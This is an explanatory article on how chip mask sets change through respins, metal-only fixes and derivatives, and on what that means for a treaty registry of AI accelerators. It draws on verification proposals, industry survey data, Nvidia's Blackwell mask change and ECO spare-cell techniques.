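# Tracking chip mask revisions: respins, metal-only changes and derivative products

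## What is a mask set, and why would a treaty registry hold one?

A photomask, or mask, is a plate that carries the pattern for all or part of one layer of a computer chip. A chip factory, or fab, uses light to copy that pattern onto a wafer, a thin silicon disc that holds dozens to thousands of chips. Each patterned layer needs at least one mask of its own, and all the masks for one version of a chip form its mask set. The set for an advanced chip has several dozen masks.

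Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit the most powerful AI systems, and most of these drafts depend on tracking accelerators, the chips built mainly for the arithmetic of AI training or use. The body running such an agreement would need to know what a fab is making, and a finished chip is hard to identify from the outside. The mask set is a better way to identify it, because every chip made in quantity comes from a mask set, and the set determines the circuit. An electron beam can pattern a wafer without masks, but far too slowly for mass production. One registry record per set could in principle describe every chip made from it, but only while the set stays the same, and sets often change.

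### How a fab builds a chip

A fab builds a chip from the bottom up, repeating much the same cycle for each layer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto a small area of the film, normally at a quarter of the mask's size, and repeats the exposure across the whole wafer. A chemical bath washes away part of the film, and the fab etches, implants or deposits material through the openings. Then it strips the film and starts on the next layer. Some patterns are too fine for a single exposure, so engineers split them over two or more masks, and a set can hold more masks than the chip has layers.

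The base layers come first. They form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, in the silicon itself. The metal layers come last and consist of many levels of wiring, joined by vertical connections called vias. The wiring has to come last because some of the steps that form transistors need temperatures around 1,000 °C, while copper wiring and the insulation around it tolerate only about 400 °C. Partway through production, a wafer therefore has all its transistors but few of its connections, and the circuit those transistors will form still depends on masks that the fab has not yet used.

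Designers of digital chips rarely draw transistors one at a time. They use a library of standard cells, which are pre-drawn blocks of transistors that each perform one small function, such as inverting a signal or storing a bit. Software arranges these cells in rows. In a block of ordinary logic, the base-layer masks therefore mostly determine which cells sit where, and the wiring masks determine how the cells connect.

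### From circuit description to wafer

Engineers first describe a chip's circuit behaviour in a language that looks much like program code, and software translates the description into a list of standard cells and the connections between them. Other software places the cells and routes the wires to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every shape on every layer. The design team checks the layout against the fab's rules and the intended circuit, then hands it over for mask making. This handover is called tape-out.

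Before a layout is written onto a mask, engineers distort its shapes to compensate for the way light blurs fine features during printing. They also add test structures and alignment marks, then break the drawing into simple pieces that a mask-writing machine can handle. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), a survey of security across a chip's life, the resulting file is often several times larger than the original layout file. The survey reports that the mask shop that receives this file is typically separate from the foundry, a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs, although the largest chip makers also run their own mask shops. It also reports that the finished masks can cost millions of dollars. Each mask carries a barcode and an ID.

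The design, the mask data and the physical masks are separate, and one can change without the others. If a fab improves its method of correcting for blur, the mask data change but the layout does not. If a plate is damaged, the mask shop can write a replacement from the same data, and the fab then has a new object with a new ID that prints the same pattern. Moving a single wire in the layout may alter the data for only one or two layers.

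A respin is a new round of masks and silicon after an earlier tape-out, and a full respin replaces every mask. A metal-only change replaces some wiring masks and keeps the base-layer masks. A derivative is a different product that reuses part of an existing design or mask set.

### What treaty proposals ask of fabs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and three include inspections inside fabs. Production looks like a good place to monitor because so few firms are involved. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

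*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of what inspectors would do in a fab. They would establish how many chips the plant makes and of what kind. The presence of EUV machines shows what class of chip a plant can make, and the floor area or the number of machines sets an upper limit on output. Inspectors could also examine a sample of chips, potentially midway through production, to confirm that they contain whatever governance circuits the agreement requires. The timing of that sample matters because a chip taken from the line before its last wiring layers are added can still be finished as different circuits.

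In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) counted fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They proposed inspections and continuous monitoring, using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production. They thought the world could set this up in under a year, on the very optimistic assumption of political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks.

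Scher and Thiergart treat the examination of chip designs as a separate, conditional measure. If an agreement requires on-chip mechanisms, such as circuits that report a chip's location, inspectors may need to check the designs for hidden ways around those mechanisms. They would then confirm that a small number of randomly chosen finished chips match the design. Many such tests might be necessary during development, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country carry them out under strict information security. An agreement that only counted chips would give inspectors no reason to examine designs.

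*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists checking that a plant makes only authorised chip designs among the possible aims of a fab inspection. That check would require a list of authorised designs, which is close to the registry discussed here. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of fabs, as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds controls before the fab, but only where an agreement restricts research into better AI chips. The three main suppliers of chip design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, could help restrict their tools to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. Foundries could also help, since they supply each customer with a design kit specific to their process.

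The answer is hard to get from finished chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, know of no non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. In theory, an inspector can strip a chip and photograph it layer by layer, but this destroys the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also discusses the concern that stripping and scanning a random sample might be too slow, because a modern chip has up to 100 layers.

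These limits strengthen the case for examining masks. A mask exists before the chips do, and mask shops routinely inspect masks without harming them. However, Harack and colleagues expect firms such as TSMC and Nvidia, and their home governments, to resist any verification of production that could expose trade secrets, and a full set of mask data contains many.

The chip registry that Harack and colleagues describe would instead list individual chips, each with a unique identifier and its current owner. That list would show who holds a chip but not, by itself, which version of which design the chip is.

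### Where the 2025 draft draws its lines

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is the most complete treaty text. It is a full draft with commentary, built around a coalition led by the United States and China. Article II defines advanced computer chips as those made on a process at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation. AI chips are a subset, "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations". The definition covers graphics processors and other accelerators, and may also cover hardware that was not designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex.

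They also make little depend on the definition. They write in their commentary that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and they use computing capacity instead. The draft measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing rate of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or with more than the corresponding amount of accelerator memory, must sit in a declared and monitored facility if its chips could be configured for training or running AI, so it hardly matters what the designer called the chips.

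This works well for data centres but less well for fabs, because a fab has wafers rather than clusters and someone has to decide which wafers count. Article VI, on production, would require monitoring of any facility "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware", with the details again left to an annex. Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transfer until the chips are in a declared cluster. Where monitoring is not feasible, production of AI chips would stop. The coalition's Executive Council could also cap annual production.

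Scher and colleagues accept that this is harder than monitoring missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving a plant if they were large enough to carry a missile. A chip's function is much harder to judge from the outside. Even so, Scher and colleagues consider current AI chips easy to tell from smartphone chips made on the same processes, because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The memory is little help inside the fab, though, because it is joined to the logic chip during packaging. Before that, an inspector would find only the circuits that connect to it. The drafters also call their description a snapshot and note that chip design "would change over time".

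### Masks and revised designs in the proposals

Masks barely appear in this literature. Even the global registry described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is built around production records, would not collect them. Manufacturers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records, with regular and surprise audits, but a technical specification is less detailed than a design.

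The articles on definitions, chip production and restricted research in the 2025 draft do not mention masks. The draft's definition of chip manufacturing equipment names lithography and etching tools but leaves the complete list to an annex, where negotiators could add masks. Koopmanschap and Barten have no category for masks or chip designs, but they group measures broadly and may have omitted a detail in one of the eight proposals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) does list "design information verification" among possible measures at fabs. In nuclear safeguards, where the phrase comes from, it means checking that a plant matches its declared layout, not checking its product.

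The texts contain only scattered remarks on revised designs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to a rule. It suggests locking fab machines to one approved design, so that a representative of the international body would have to authorise each machine before it could make a different one. The suggestion applies to a small security processor that would sit alongside AI chips and enforce an agreement, and that would be made in a fab under close international oversight. Extending it to commercial chips would require deciding whether a bug fix that changes two wiring layers counts as a different design.

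Article VIII of the 2025 draft restricts the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips", and a technical body would sort such work into research that it monitors and research that it bans. A correction that leaves speed unchanged would presumably be allowed, but a revision that lets the same product run faster might not be. The article has no separate provision for changes to an existing chip.

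The draft does contain a register, which parties must update at least every 90 days. It lists clusters of installed chips by location, type, quantity and serial number. If a chip and its corrected version were recorded as the same type, the entries would not distinguish them.

A registry of mask sets would close that gap when an entry was filed, but the entry could go out of date. Some months later, an inspector might find four wiring masks in the fab whose IDs are not on record. The designer may have fixed a fault, the fab may have replaced worn masks, or the line may now be making another product. If the fab must report every new mask, most reports will concern changes that make no difference to the chip, but if it must report only new products, it decides what counts as new.

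## Why do chips change after first tape-out, and how often?

Fabs receive new masks for at least six reasons. Of these, only fixing a logic bug normally changes what the circuit computes, and even then the goal is usually to make the chip match its original specification.

| Reason for the new masks | Masks that typically change | Effect on the chip's function |
|---|---|---|
| Logic bug | A few wiring masks for a small fix, most or all of the set for a large one | Corrects a wrong result |
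| Timing or power fault | A few wiring masks, or more if transistors need resizing | Same results, at a different speed or power |
| Poor yield | Anything from one layer to most of the set | None, but more of the chips work |
| Corrected optical pattern | One or a few | None |
| Worn or damaged mask | One, remade from the same data | None |
| Move to a slightly smaller process | All | Usually none, but the chip is smaller |

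The mask counts are rules of thumb, because chip makers rarely publish which masks they replaced. According to ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier, small design fixes may change a few metal layers, while larger ones may need changes to many layers or a full respin. One anonymous commenter on SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research newsletter, wrote that most respins affect only a few masks, and that about 99% of the pattern on a replaced mask normally stays the same. Another had only heard colleagues use "respin" for changes that reach the base layers. On advanced processes, such a change also replaces most of the lower wiring masks, so it costs nearly as much as a new set. The two commenters may be using the word differently, which matters when a survey asks engineers how many spins their chip took.

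### Faults, wear and shrinks

A logic bug is a mistake in the circuit description that makes the chip give a wrong answer or stop for some combination of inputs. Designers first look for a software or firmware workaround, since that needs no new masks. If they find none, the repair may need only a few extra gates and some rerouted wires, which a metal-only change can often provide.

A timing fault leaves the logic correct but lets a signal reach a storage cell at the wrong moment. If the signal comes too late, the maker can slow the chip's clock and sell it at a lower speed. If it comes too early, it overwrites a value that the cell has not yet captured. A slower clock does not fix this, so the maker usually has to order new masks. Power faults include supply wires too thin to hold the voltage steady, and widening them may fix the fault without new transistors.

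Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A design can be logically correct and still yield badly, for example because two wires run too close together for the fab to print them reliably. The fix moves or widens some shapes without changing how working chips behave.

Fabs also order new masks for reasons unrelated to design faults. They may have refined their blur correction or need to replace worn masks. Under the ultraviolet light of a lithography machine, a haze of tiny crystals can grow on a mask, and repeated cleaning damages the film that carries the pattern. A fab with large orders may also buy several identical masks for one layer so that several machines can print it at once.

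A shrink moves a finished design to a slightly smaller process. TSMC's 55-nanometre process, for instance, was a 90% linear shrink of its 65-nanometre process, and customers could move a design to it with modest changes. Every mask was new, but the circuit stayed essentially the same.

The number of new masks is a poor indicator of whether a chip's function has changed. A shrink replaces the whole set without changing the circuit, while a logic fix may change the circuit by replacing only two masks.

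### How often the first masks are good enough

The best-known figures come from a survey run about every two years by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells software for designing and checking chips. Engineers report how many spins their chip needed before production. A project achieves first-silicon success if the first spin is good enough to sell.

For some 20 years, about 30% of projects achieved first-silicon success. The share was 32% in 2020 (Siemens, 2021) and 24% in 2022, according to *Part 12*, a Siemens blog post on that year's results. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, by Siemens' chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, gives 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026.

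Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, published on Siemens' training site, had a sample of 604 people. Of these, 284 worked on FPGAs, which customers configure after manufacture and which need no new masks for each design. The other 320 worked on chips with a fixed circuit. The 5% refers to this group, so it represents about 16 people. Even a perfectly random sample of 320 would have an error of two or three points either way, but that is too small to explain a fall of more than nine points.

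A change in who answered the survey is a more serious problem. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 Siemens recruited from industry lists, including the membership of its own training site. From 2024 it used a commercial sample provider and screened people for relevant experience. The wording of the recurring questions stayed the same, but the new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems. Siemens advises caution in comparing exact values from before and after the change, so the drop from 24% to 14.4% is less certain than the drop from 14.4% to 5%.

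Siemens has, however, published two conflicting accounts of the 2024 sample. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, on the 2024 results, describes a random sample of 597 people from several purchased industry lists. If that were right, the break would fall between 2024 and 2026, and the latest drop would be the doubtful one. The methodology paper is probably more reliable, since Siemens wrote it to explain the change.

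The 2026 survey also had an unusually large number of respondents working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. This makes it more useful for a treaty registry, which would mostly track such chips, but it may also have lowered the success rate, because these chips are hard to get right. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster reports that the decline up to 2024 was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Foster does not think the 2026 data show that any single factor caused the fall.

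Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result, since a falling success rate gives customers a reason to buy checking software. But the central finding does not depend on the latest figure, because even at the old success rate of 30%, seven projects in ten needed at least one respin. At 5%, nineteen in twenty do. A registry that recorded each chip only at its first tape-out would therefore be out of date for most products before they went on sale.

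### How many spins, and why

Foster writes that the overwhelming majority of the 2026 respondents reported several spins before production. Some of these spins are planned. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, a 2025 article on the previous survey, Frank Schirrmeister of the design-software firm Synopsys said that half of projects do a second round and that some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins. According to the article, large companies that design chips for their own use often budget for a respin. A low success rate therefore partly reflects planned respins, as well as unexpected mistakes.

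Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, is trying to reduce revisions. Nenni (2026), in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, quotes the rule Tan described to an investor conference. Engineers should take a chip to production from A0, its first silicon. They keep their jobs if it needs one major revision, labelled B0, but beyond that, Tan said, "you are fired". He admitted that Intel did not yet have such a culture.

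Logic and functional errors have consistently been the most common cause of respins. In 2022 the next most common were analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield, in that order, according to SemiWiki, an industry site. Analog circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as those from a sensor, and engineers often have to tune them on real silicon. Analog problems occurred on old processes as well as new ones, with chips at 7 nanometres or below making up only about 16% of the cases. Nearly half of designs with fewer than a million gates had a respin because of analog problems.

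Many logic errors start in the specification. Foster's 2022 analysis found that design errors were the main root cause, but engineers also complained about specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins to design errors linked to changed specifications.

The causes of respins have since become more varied. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that in 2024 the share of respins involving logic errors was stable or falling, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were rising. The 2026 respondents also named firmware, power, clocking and timing. Because one project can report several causes, the percentages add up to more than 100 and do not show what fraction of respins changed a chip's function.

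The survey has two larger gaps for a registry. It counts spins rather than masks, so a change to two wiring layers may count the same as a new set of 70 masks, or may not count at all if the respondent uses "spin" only for base-layer changes. It also stops at production, so it leaves out later revisions to raise yield or cut cost and every replacement for a worn mask.

The number of designs is growing too. Matt Graham of Cadence, another design-software firm, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match.

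### What a respin costs

A full mask set costs more with each process generation. SemiAnalysis puts the price at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes between 90 and 45 nanometres, more than $1 million at 28 nanometres, more than $10 million at 7 nanometres and close to $40 million at 3 nanometres.

The most detailed comparison of full and partial mask sets is in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025). Liu, Chen and colleagues propose an unusual system of 16 chips with a language model's weights built into their wiring. They estimate that a full set of about 70 masks costs about $30 million at 5 nanometres. All 16 chips share 60 of those masks. The other 10, which define the upper wiring (levels eight to eleven), differ from chip to chip.

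To update the model, the owner would replace only those 10 masks for each chip. Liu and colleagues estimate that the new masks would cost $36.9 million for all 16 chips, or about $2.3 million per chip, roughly 8% of the price of a full set. Wafers, testing and packaging bring the total cost of the update to $44.3 million.

The saving is so large because the expensive masks are for the lower layers. The finest layers need EUV lithography, and an EUV mask costs five to eight times as much as an ordinary one. A 5-nanometre design has about a dozen EUV masks, according to SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*. If 12 of the 70 masks are EUV masks at 6.5 times the ordinary price, an ordinary mask costs about $0.22 million, close to the $0.23 million implied by the update figure. An EUV mask would then cost about $1.4 million, and the 12 together would make up more than half the price of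 the set.

This is a favourable case for metal-only changes. Liu and colleagues have laid out and simulated their chip but not manufactured it, and they deliberately kept every change in the coarse upper wiring. A bug fix has to change the layers where the bug is. If those include one of the lowest wiring levels, where EUV masks are common, each EUV mask would cost over $1 million, though the total would still be far below $30 million.

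Good figures for time are harder to find. Writing one advanced mask takes about 12 hours even on the fastest machines, according to a SemiAnalysis commenter. An engineer on SemiWiki's forum wrote that a mask shop can make, inspect and repair a mask in a few days, but that preparing the data for a leading-edge chip can take weeks or months. The fab then needs about 10 weeks to process a 5-nanometre wafer.

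A full respin starts again from bare silicon, so it takes the whole 10 weeks in the fab, plus data preparation before and packaging and testing after. A metal-only change can start from held wafers, which the fab stopped after the base layers and kept in case of a revision. If wiring takes about half the fab time, which is a rough assumption, the new chips would leave the fab after about five weeks. If the maker did not hold any wafers, a metal-only change does not save this time.

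### The Blackwell mask change

In 2024 Nvidia changed the masks of Blackwell, its new generation of AI accelerators, between the first customer samples and volume production. This is the best-documented recent case involving the kind of chip a treaty would cover. Nvidia confirmed the change but not its details, and most of the reported details come from unnamed sources.

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and expected to ship it in the second quarter. On 3 August, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that design flaws would delay the chips. Nvidia gave its own account with its quarterly results on 28 August, and The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says "Blackwell" GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* gives the statements in full. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, wrote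 that Nvidia had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield". The chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the change was complete and that "there were no functional changes necessary". Production would begin in Nvidia's fourth financial quarter, which runs from November to January.

Huang went further in Copenhagen that October, saying that the chip had worked but that a design flaw had kept the yield low. "It was 100% Nvidia's fault," he said (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*). This is consistent with the August statement, because a layout flaw can ruin many chips without affecting what the surviving ones compute.

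Nvidia's statements don't specify which layers changed or how many. Other reports do, but they partly conflict. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) attributes the problem to packaging. A Blackwell package uses small silicon bridges to connect two large compute dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. The materials expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can warp the package. Patel and colleagues relayed rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, the top few wiring layers of the main die, and the layout of the solder bumps that connect the die to the package.

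A later report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, summarised in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production*, described a change to six mask layers. It attributed the fault to instability in the metal layers and concluded that Nvidia did not need a new tape-out. This uses "tape-out" narrowly, since the mask shop would still have needed new data for the six layers.

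The two reports are fairly consistent, because the die connects to the package through its top wiring and bumps. If both are right, Blackwell had a metal-only change, and six upper-layer masks at the prices above would have cost about $1.4 million. But neither report names its sources, and Nvidia has confirmed only that it changed the GPU's mask to improve yield.

The masks were a small part of the cost. In the same quarter, Nvidia wrote down $908 million, which The Next Platform attributes mainly to failed Blackwell parts. That is about 30 times the estimated price of a complete 5-nanometre mask set. A company with that much stock at risk and $30 billion in quarterly revenue will replace as many masks as it needs to, so mask prices would do little to limit the number of revisions a registry has to handle.

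The delay was also longer than one might expect from the time saved in the fab. In Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4*, Patel puts it at about three months, and the analyst Patrick Moorhead says that the mask change "undoubtedly cost the company months". Jack Gold, another analyst, thought that changing a mask was not a big deal in itself, and that it was harder to make sure the new one had no flaws. According to the Commercial Times report, Nvidia had solved the problem by July but would not have the updated chip ready until late October. The masks don't account for the whole delay, because TSMC was also short of capacity for the new kind of package.

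Blackwell also shows why a product may not correspond to a single registry entry. Its bridges are separate pieces of silicon with their own masks, so redesigning a bridge would have changed the product without changing the GPU's masks. Huang said that a working Blackwell computer needed seven different types of chip, all designed from scratch and entering production at the same time. ITPro's *Jensen Huang just issued a big update on Nvidia's Blackwell chip flaws* reports that Nvidia expected to ship some of the low-yielding units in 2024 to meet demand. If those units came from the original masks, customers received two versions of the GPU under one product name.

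## How can new metal masks change a chip whose transistors are already fixed?

Blackwell's new masks raised the yield without changing the GPU's function. New wiring can also change what a chip computes, but only if the die has spare transistors. Designers of large digital chips therefore usually include some unused logic before tape-out. If a fault turns up later, new wiring can disconnect the faulty gates and connect unused ones in their place.

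Engineers call a late edit to a design an engineering change order, or ECO. They can add and move cells freely until the masks are made, but a metal-only change leaves the cells in place and can use only the transistors already on the die.

### From fault to new masks

Engineers first find the fault on real silicon. *Reap What You Sow*, a 2008 University of Michigan paper by Chang, Markov and Bertacco, describes how to test a repair before paying for masks. A focused ion beam can cut wires on a single die and add new ones. The method is too slow for mass production and has difficulty reaching the lowest wiring or drawing long wires, but a few modified dies can show whether a repair works.

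The engineers then correct the circuit description and run it through the design software again to produce a new list of gates. In *ECO Flow Integration Based on Mask-configurable Logic and Conformal ECO*, a presentation by engineers at the chip maker STMicroelectronics and at Cadence, Petit and Challier recommend using the same version of the software as before, because otherwise the new list may differ from the old one in many places unrelated to the repair. For a tiny fix, engineers can edit the list by hand. In *Advanced Synthesis ECOs with Gate Array Fillers*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, Shah (2014) gives an example that adds three gates.

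Software next finds where the old and new circuits differ. It divides each circuit into logic cones, each containing all the gates that feed one output or one storage cell. It then tries to prove that each old cone gives the same result as its new counterpart for every possible input. Old cones that match are kept, even if their gates differ from those in the new circuit. For the rest, the software writes a patch, the smallest set of new gates and connections it can find. *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis* (2026) presents a way to compute such patches at an earlier stage, from a more abstract description of the chip. Its seven test designs have up to nearly 1,000 nodes, and the changes range from small tweaks to structural rewrites.

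The patch still consists of ideal gates, which software must match to real ones on the die. The software first checks whether the die has enough unused gates of the right types, then assigns them. Jiang and Chang (2012), in *ECOS*, give a small example in which an OR gate should have been an AND and the die has two spare AND gates. The total wire length is 20,000 units with the nearer gate and 23,000 with the other, compared with 22,000 before the repair.

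When a chip needs many repairs at once, the same spare gate may be the best choice for several. Jiang and Chang solve this with the stable marriage algorithm, which pairs two groups using ranked preferences. For each repair, they rank the spare gates by the extra wire needed, and for each spare gate they rank the repairs in the same way. The algorithm then finds a pairing in which no repair and spare gate would both get a higher-ranked match by being paired with each other instead. The old OR gate stays on the die because its transistors cannot move. The engineers disconnect it, tie its inputs to a constant voltage and keep it as a spare for this change or a later one.

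Routing software now has to fit the new wires among the existing ones. According to *Answers to Top 10 Questions on Performing ECOs in EDI System* (wally1, 2013), a post on Cadence's user site, engineers can specify which layers the router may change, such as the first three metal layers, and freeze the rest. Each frozen layer avoids the need for a new mask but leaves less room for the new wires. The router ignores metal fill, the unconnected pieces of metal that keep each layer even, so engineers afterwards trim the fill wherever it touches a new wire.

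The engineers then check that every signal still arrives on time. They also run formal verification, which compares the final circuit with the corrected description mathematically, without trying test inputs. If either check fails, they change the patch and route it again. Shah calls formal verification the most important and time-consuming step of his method.

Language models have begun to make some of these repeated decisions. In *WaveletECO*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) use a model late in a chip's design to choose each timing or electrical repair based on the results of the previous round. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model that is small enough to run locally, and estimate that it costs about 1/147 as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

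Once the design passes, the mask shop writes new masks for the changed layers.

### Spare cells and metal-configurable cells

The unused logic comes in two forms. Spare cells are complete gates that designers scatter over the chip in advance. *Novel Spare Cell Architecture* (Kumar, Saxena and colleagues, 2013) describes them as having inputs tied to a fixed voltage and unconnected outputs. Metal-configurable cells are groups of unwired transistors that become gates only when new masks connect them.

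Designers can put metal-configurable cells in a chip's empty space. A row of standard cells always has some gaps, which designers fill with filler cells to keep the power lines and the underlying silicon regions continuous. If the filler cells are metal-configurable, they also provide a reserve of logic. *Method and system for generating layout diagram for semiconductor device*, a TSMC patent (Chiu, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), lists what such a cell can become, including an inverter, a NAND, a NOR, an XOR, a multiplexer (which selects one of several inputs) and a flip-flop (which stores one bit).

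| | Spare cells | Metal-configurable cells |
|---|---|---|
| On the die before a change | Complete, idle gates | Unwired transistors |
| Function | Fixed before tape-out | Chosen at the time of the change |
| Position | Wherever designers scattered them | Mostly gaps that need filler anyway |
| Leakage while unused | Small | None |
| Speed once in use | That of an ordinary gate | About 20% slower |
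| Masks a change needs | Wiring only | Wiring and usually the contacts |

The biggest advantage of metal-configurable cells is flexibility. A chip may have thousands of spare NAND gates and still lack the one flip-flop that a repair needs, but metal-configurable cells can supply either if enough of them lie side by side. In the library used in *ECO Optimization Using Metal-Configurable Gate-Array Spare Cells* (Chang, Jiang and Chang, 2013), an inverter takes one tile, the smallest unit, and a flip-flop takes six. In Shah's library, a simple gate takes two and a storage element nine. Small repairs can therefore leave plenty of free tiles but no six in a row. Chang, Jiang and Chang wrote their software to avoid this by keeping as many future combinations available as possible.

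Transistors leak a small current even when idle, and spare cells leak because they are complete gates with a power supply. *Metal ECO implementation using Mask Programmable cells* (Wadhwa and Gupta, 2015), by engineers at the chip maker NXP, compares spare cells with metal-configurable filler on a 28-nanometre block. About 1,000 spare cells increased the block's leakage by 0.2%, while the filler added none. On a full chip with 44,500 spare cells, using filler instead saved about 110 milliwatts. That is useful in a battery-powered device but negligible for an accelerator that draws several hundred watts.

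However, metal-configurable cells usually need one more new mask than spare cells do, for the contacts. These are the short vertical plugs that join the transistors to the first level of wiring. A spare cell already has its contacts, so a repair only needs to connect to its inputs and outputs. A metal-configurable cell has no contacts where the new gate needs them, and Wadhwa and Gupta consider the extra contact mask the method's main drawback. Spare cells are cheaper if suitable ones are close by.

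A metal-configurable gate is also about 20% slower than a standard gate of the same driving strength. Distance often matters more, because a signal on a modern chip can lose more time in a long wire than in a gate. Chang, Jiang and Chang therefore argue that a slower gate next to the fault is better than a faster one far away. For the many chips that have both spare cells and metal-configurable cells, they suggest using spare cells for simple repairs and metal-configurable cells for difficult ones.

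### Turning an XOR gate into a NAND

Chang, Markov and Bertacco illustrate why placement matters with a circuit in which one XOR gate should have been a NAND. Both gates have two inputs, but an XOR outputs 1 only when they differ, while a NAND outputs 1 unless both are 1.

| Inputs | XOR | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The XOR and NAND outputs differ for only one of the four input combinations, so the fault might easily escape testing before tape-out. The repair is also simple in principle. The engineers disconnect the XOR, connect its two input signals to a spare NAND, and send the NAND's output where the XOR's output used to go.

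If a spare NAND sits beside the XOR, the new wires are short and hardly anything else on the chip has to move. If the nearest one is far away, the input signals have to travel there and the result has to travel back. The logic is then correct, but the signal may arrive too late, causing a timing fault.

The spares nearby may also be of the wrong type. If the repair needs a NAND, a spare AND followed by a spare inverter will do, but this uses an extra gate and an extra wire. If only NOR gates are available, the repair takes four of them. Two invert the inputs, a third combines the results into an AND, and the fourth inverts that. The signal then passes through three gates in a row instead of one.

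A repair can sometimes reuse the gate it disconnects. An XOR with one input tied to 1 acts as an inverter, so a disconnected XOR and one spare AND can together make a NAND. Jiang and Chang's software ties inputs to constants and reuses gates that a repair has freed.

### Where to put the spares

Designers have little public evidence on how to place spare cells. They usually go by the bugs found in earlier chips, and companies keep those data confidential. Chang, Markov and Bertacco surveyed existing methods and found them only in patents, without test results, so they ran their own tests. They used a 180-nanometre library to lay out ten circuits, from a block of 67 cells to an encryption core of about 100,000. The circuits included a complete small processor and several of its parts.

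In their first test, they looked for the gates that make the most useful spares. They took signals from a small area, fed them to a single gate of each type and counted how often the output matched a signal already in that area. A repaired signal usually differs only slightly from an existing one, so a gate that scores well should be good for repairs. The inverter, NAND and NOR were the best all-round choices because they are useful and small. XOR was the least useful. Multiplexers did well in control logic, which mostly chooses between alternatives, but not in arithmetic.

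In control logic, a single gate could often recreate an existing signal, but this was much harder in arithmetic units because neighbouring signals have little in common. A bug in an arithmetic unit may also affect all 32 or 64 bits of a number, and the repair then needs many gates at once. Such bugs are rare because designers check arithmetic units heavily and reuse them between chips, and the paper recommends putting more spares in control logic.

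Chang, Markov and Bertacco then simulated repairs by rebuilding one to six connected cells from nearby spares, rerouting the circuit and measuring the added delay. They ran each setting 50 times. Their choice of spares added 23% less delay than one using only the two most common gate types, and 4% less than a fixed mix of seven types.

The placement test compared three arrangements, with spares making up about 4% of each circuit:

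- single cells put into whatever gaps remained after layout
- groups of nine cells spaced evenly before layout
- single cells spaced evenly before layout

Evenly spaced single spare cells added 37% less delay than cells put into leftover gaps and 17% less than cells placed in groups of nine. However, repairs using the groups disturbed fewer pieces of existing wire, and even spacing made the circuit's wires 0.9% longer before any repair.

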